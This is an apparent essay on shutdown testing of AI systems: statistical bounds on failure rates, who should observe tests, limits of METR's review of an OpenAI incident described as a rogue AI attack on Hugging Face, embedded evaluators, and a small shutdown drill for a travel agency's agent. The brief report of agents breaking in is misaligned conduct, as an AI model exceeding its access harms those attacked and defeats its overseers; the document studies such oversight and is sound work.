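For more than about ten tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation. The bound is the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate may be much lower. But after three years without a failure, Larkfield still could not rule out that its path fails one time in five. No developer will run enough full tests to show that its path fails less than once in 100 attempts, the standard that some industrial safety devices have to meet.

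The nightly test passes 299 times in less than a year. Those passes are good evidence that the command can stop a copy on spare servers, but no evidence about whether anyone answers the phone at the cloud partner. Even for the command, the calculation is too optimistic, because tests run the same way every night are not independent. Full tests vary more, since they happen at different hours with different people on call. But the system also changes between full tests, so a pass from three years ago is weak evidence about today's shutdown path.

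One failure in 12 tests raises the upper bound from 22 to 34 per cent. A developer will be tempted to repair the fault, drop the failed test from the count and keep the 11 passes. If it did this every time, its record would never show a failure. A fairer rule is to restart the count from zero after a repair, as Larkfield does after its first test. The observer should also know in advance how many tests the developer plans, so that nobody can leave one out unnoticed.

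The formula also applies to the search. An outsider who finds all six planted copies could still be missing up to 39 per cent of such copies, by the same 95 per cent standard.

### Who should watch

Larkfield's security team could watch the tests at little cost, but it works for the same executives as the people it would be grading. A large customer would have more reason to be strict but may not know what to check. Specialist AI evaluators know what to check, and in 2026 several worked inside leading developers, on terms the developers largely set.

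The outside review of OpenAI's July incident, which Casar criticised for its six days of supervised access, was one such case. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research conducted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary under the same title that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the break-in were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything non-public and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its agents came on 19 July, after the dates under review, so the team did not examine the stop or the checkpoint that staff missed.

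Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives that period as 7 to 13 July, which is one week rather than two and a half weeks. This is close to what happened in practice, since virtually all the transcripts the team read were from 7 July or later. But OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly to fill gaps it had pointed out in the data, and METR states that it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

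METR had negotiated different terms for a pilot earlier in the year. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved what METR could disclose about it, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

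If Larkfield could withdraw from a shutdown test without announcing it, it could do so at four in the morning, when the outsider found the bank's copy. The public would then see only the tests that went well. Before the first test, Larkfield should therefore announce that an outsider will report on it, while keeping the date secret.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The first, which they recommend as a minimum for leading AI systems, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

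On this scale, Larkfield's test would probably fall near the second level. The observers do their own search but rely on Larkfield and its partner to disclose every site. They could find a forgotten copy, but might not find one that an executive had hidden in an undisclosed data centre. Forgotten copies are the more likely problem, so a test at this level is still well worth running.

Dario Amodei has promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic and wants other leading developers to grant it too. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes their job as checking that companies keep their safety commitments and reporting incidents, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. All leading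 developers would have to give them "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could also block a model's release or its use inside the company.

Permanent access would solve several of the problems with OpenAI's review. An evaluator who is there all year can see what has changed since the last test and talk to the people on call. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, including how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but the point about procedures clearly applies to shutdown. Employee-like access wouldn't be enough,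 though, because most employees can't order a shutdown of the company's model on a Sunday night. A law that adopted the proposal would also have to give evaluators the right to call a test.

Anthropic has already begun giving a METR team this kind of access, which it announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These accounts can both be true, but how freely METR can publish depends heavily on what counts as sensitive.

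*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, whereas a bank supervisor has the government's authority. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. These are serious objections to relying on METR to restrain Anthropic, but they matter less for observing a shutdown, because the observer mostly records times and counts copies, and a second observer can check both.

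Funding evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators and no standard for what they may see or how they should report. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

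Larkfield can adopt some of this without waiting for a law. A group of its customers draws the observers by lot from a list of qualified firms, and Larkfield pays the fee before the test so that the fee can't depend on the result. The observers may interview anyone who took part. They read the list of 44 places on Larkfield's premises and don't take a copy, since it would be valuable to a thief or a competitor. Larkfield may redact the names and locations of its systems, but not the times, the number of surviving copies or the fact that it redacted something. A shutdown test is easier to report openly than most AI evaluations because its main results reveal nothing about how the company trains its models.

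### A shorter test for deployers

A deployer can run a smaller version of this test on its own product. For example, if a travel agency uses an AI agent to change bookings and pay refunds, two employees can run the test on a quiet evening while colleagues deal with customers by hand.

They first list everything the agent can reach. It has 14 permissions, which three departments granted at different times. They also list its scheduled jobs and check whether the software will switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. For the agency, "stopped" means the agent takes no new action, nobody can use its passwords and none of its queued jobs will run. The manager sets a 30-minute limit.

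The agency also needs to decide who may give the order. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* repeats a US government guideline that companies should assign responsibility for deactivating an AI system, and that people should understand who has it. The manager can check whether employees understand this by asking three of them, separately, who may switch the agent off. If they name different people, at least some of them don't know who is responsible, even if the responsibility has been formally assigned.

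The two employees close the chat window within a minute and stop the agent's program after four. Withdrawing the permissions takes until minute 38, because nobody remembers who controls the payment account. A colleague who did not set up the agent then tries its old passwords, and one of the 14 still works. The next morning, the payment records show two refunds that the agent had queued before the test. The agency has missed its time limit and failed two of the three parts of its definition, in a test that took one evening and cost it two refunds.

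The manager should also ask the developer for its latest shutdown test, the date that test expires, and an emergency phone number. Calling the number once at night will show whether anyone answers. If the developer has no test to show, the agency should plan as though only its own stop will work.

This test is cheap enough to run every month, so the agency could reach 12 clean tests in one year, while Larkfield would need three years. The agency should also repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new permission, the developer replaces the model, or someone who knows the procedure leaves. Once the agency passes, it can tell its customers how quickly it can stop its agent and when it last did so.
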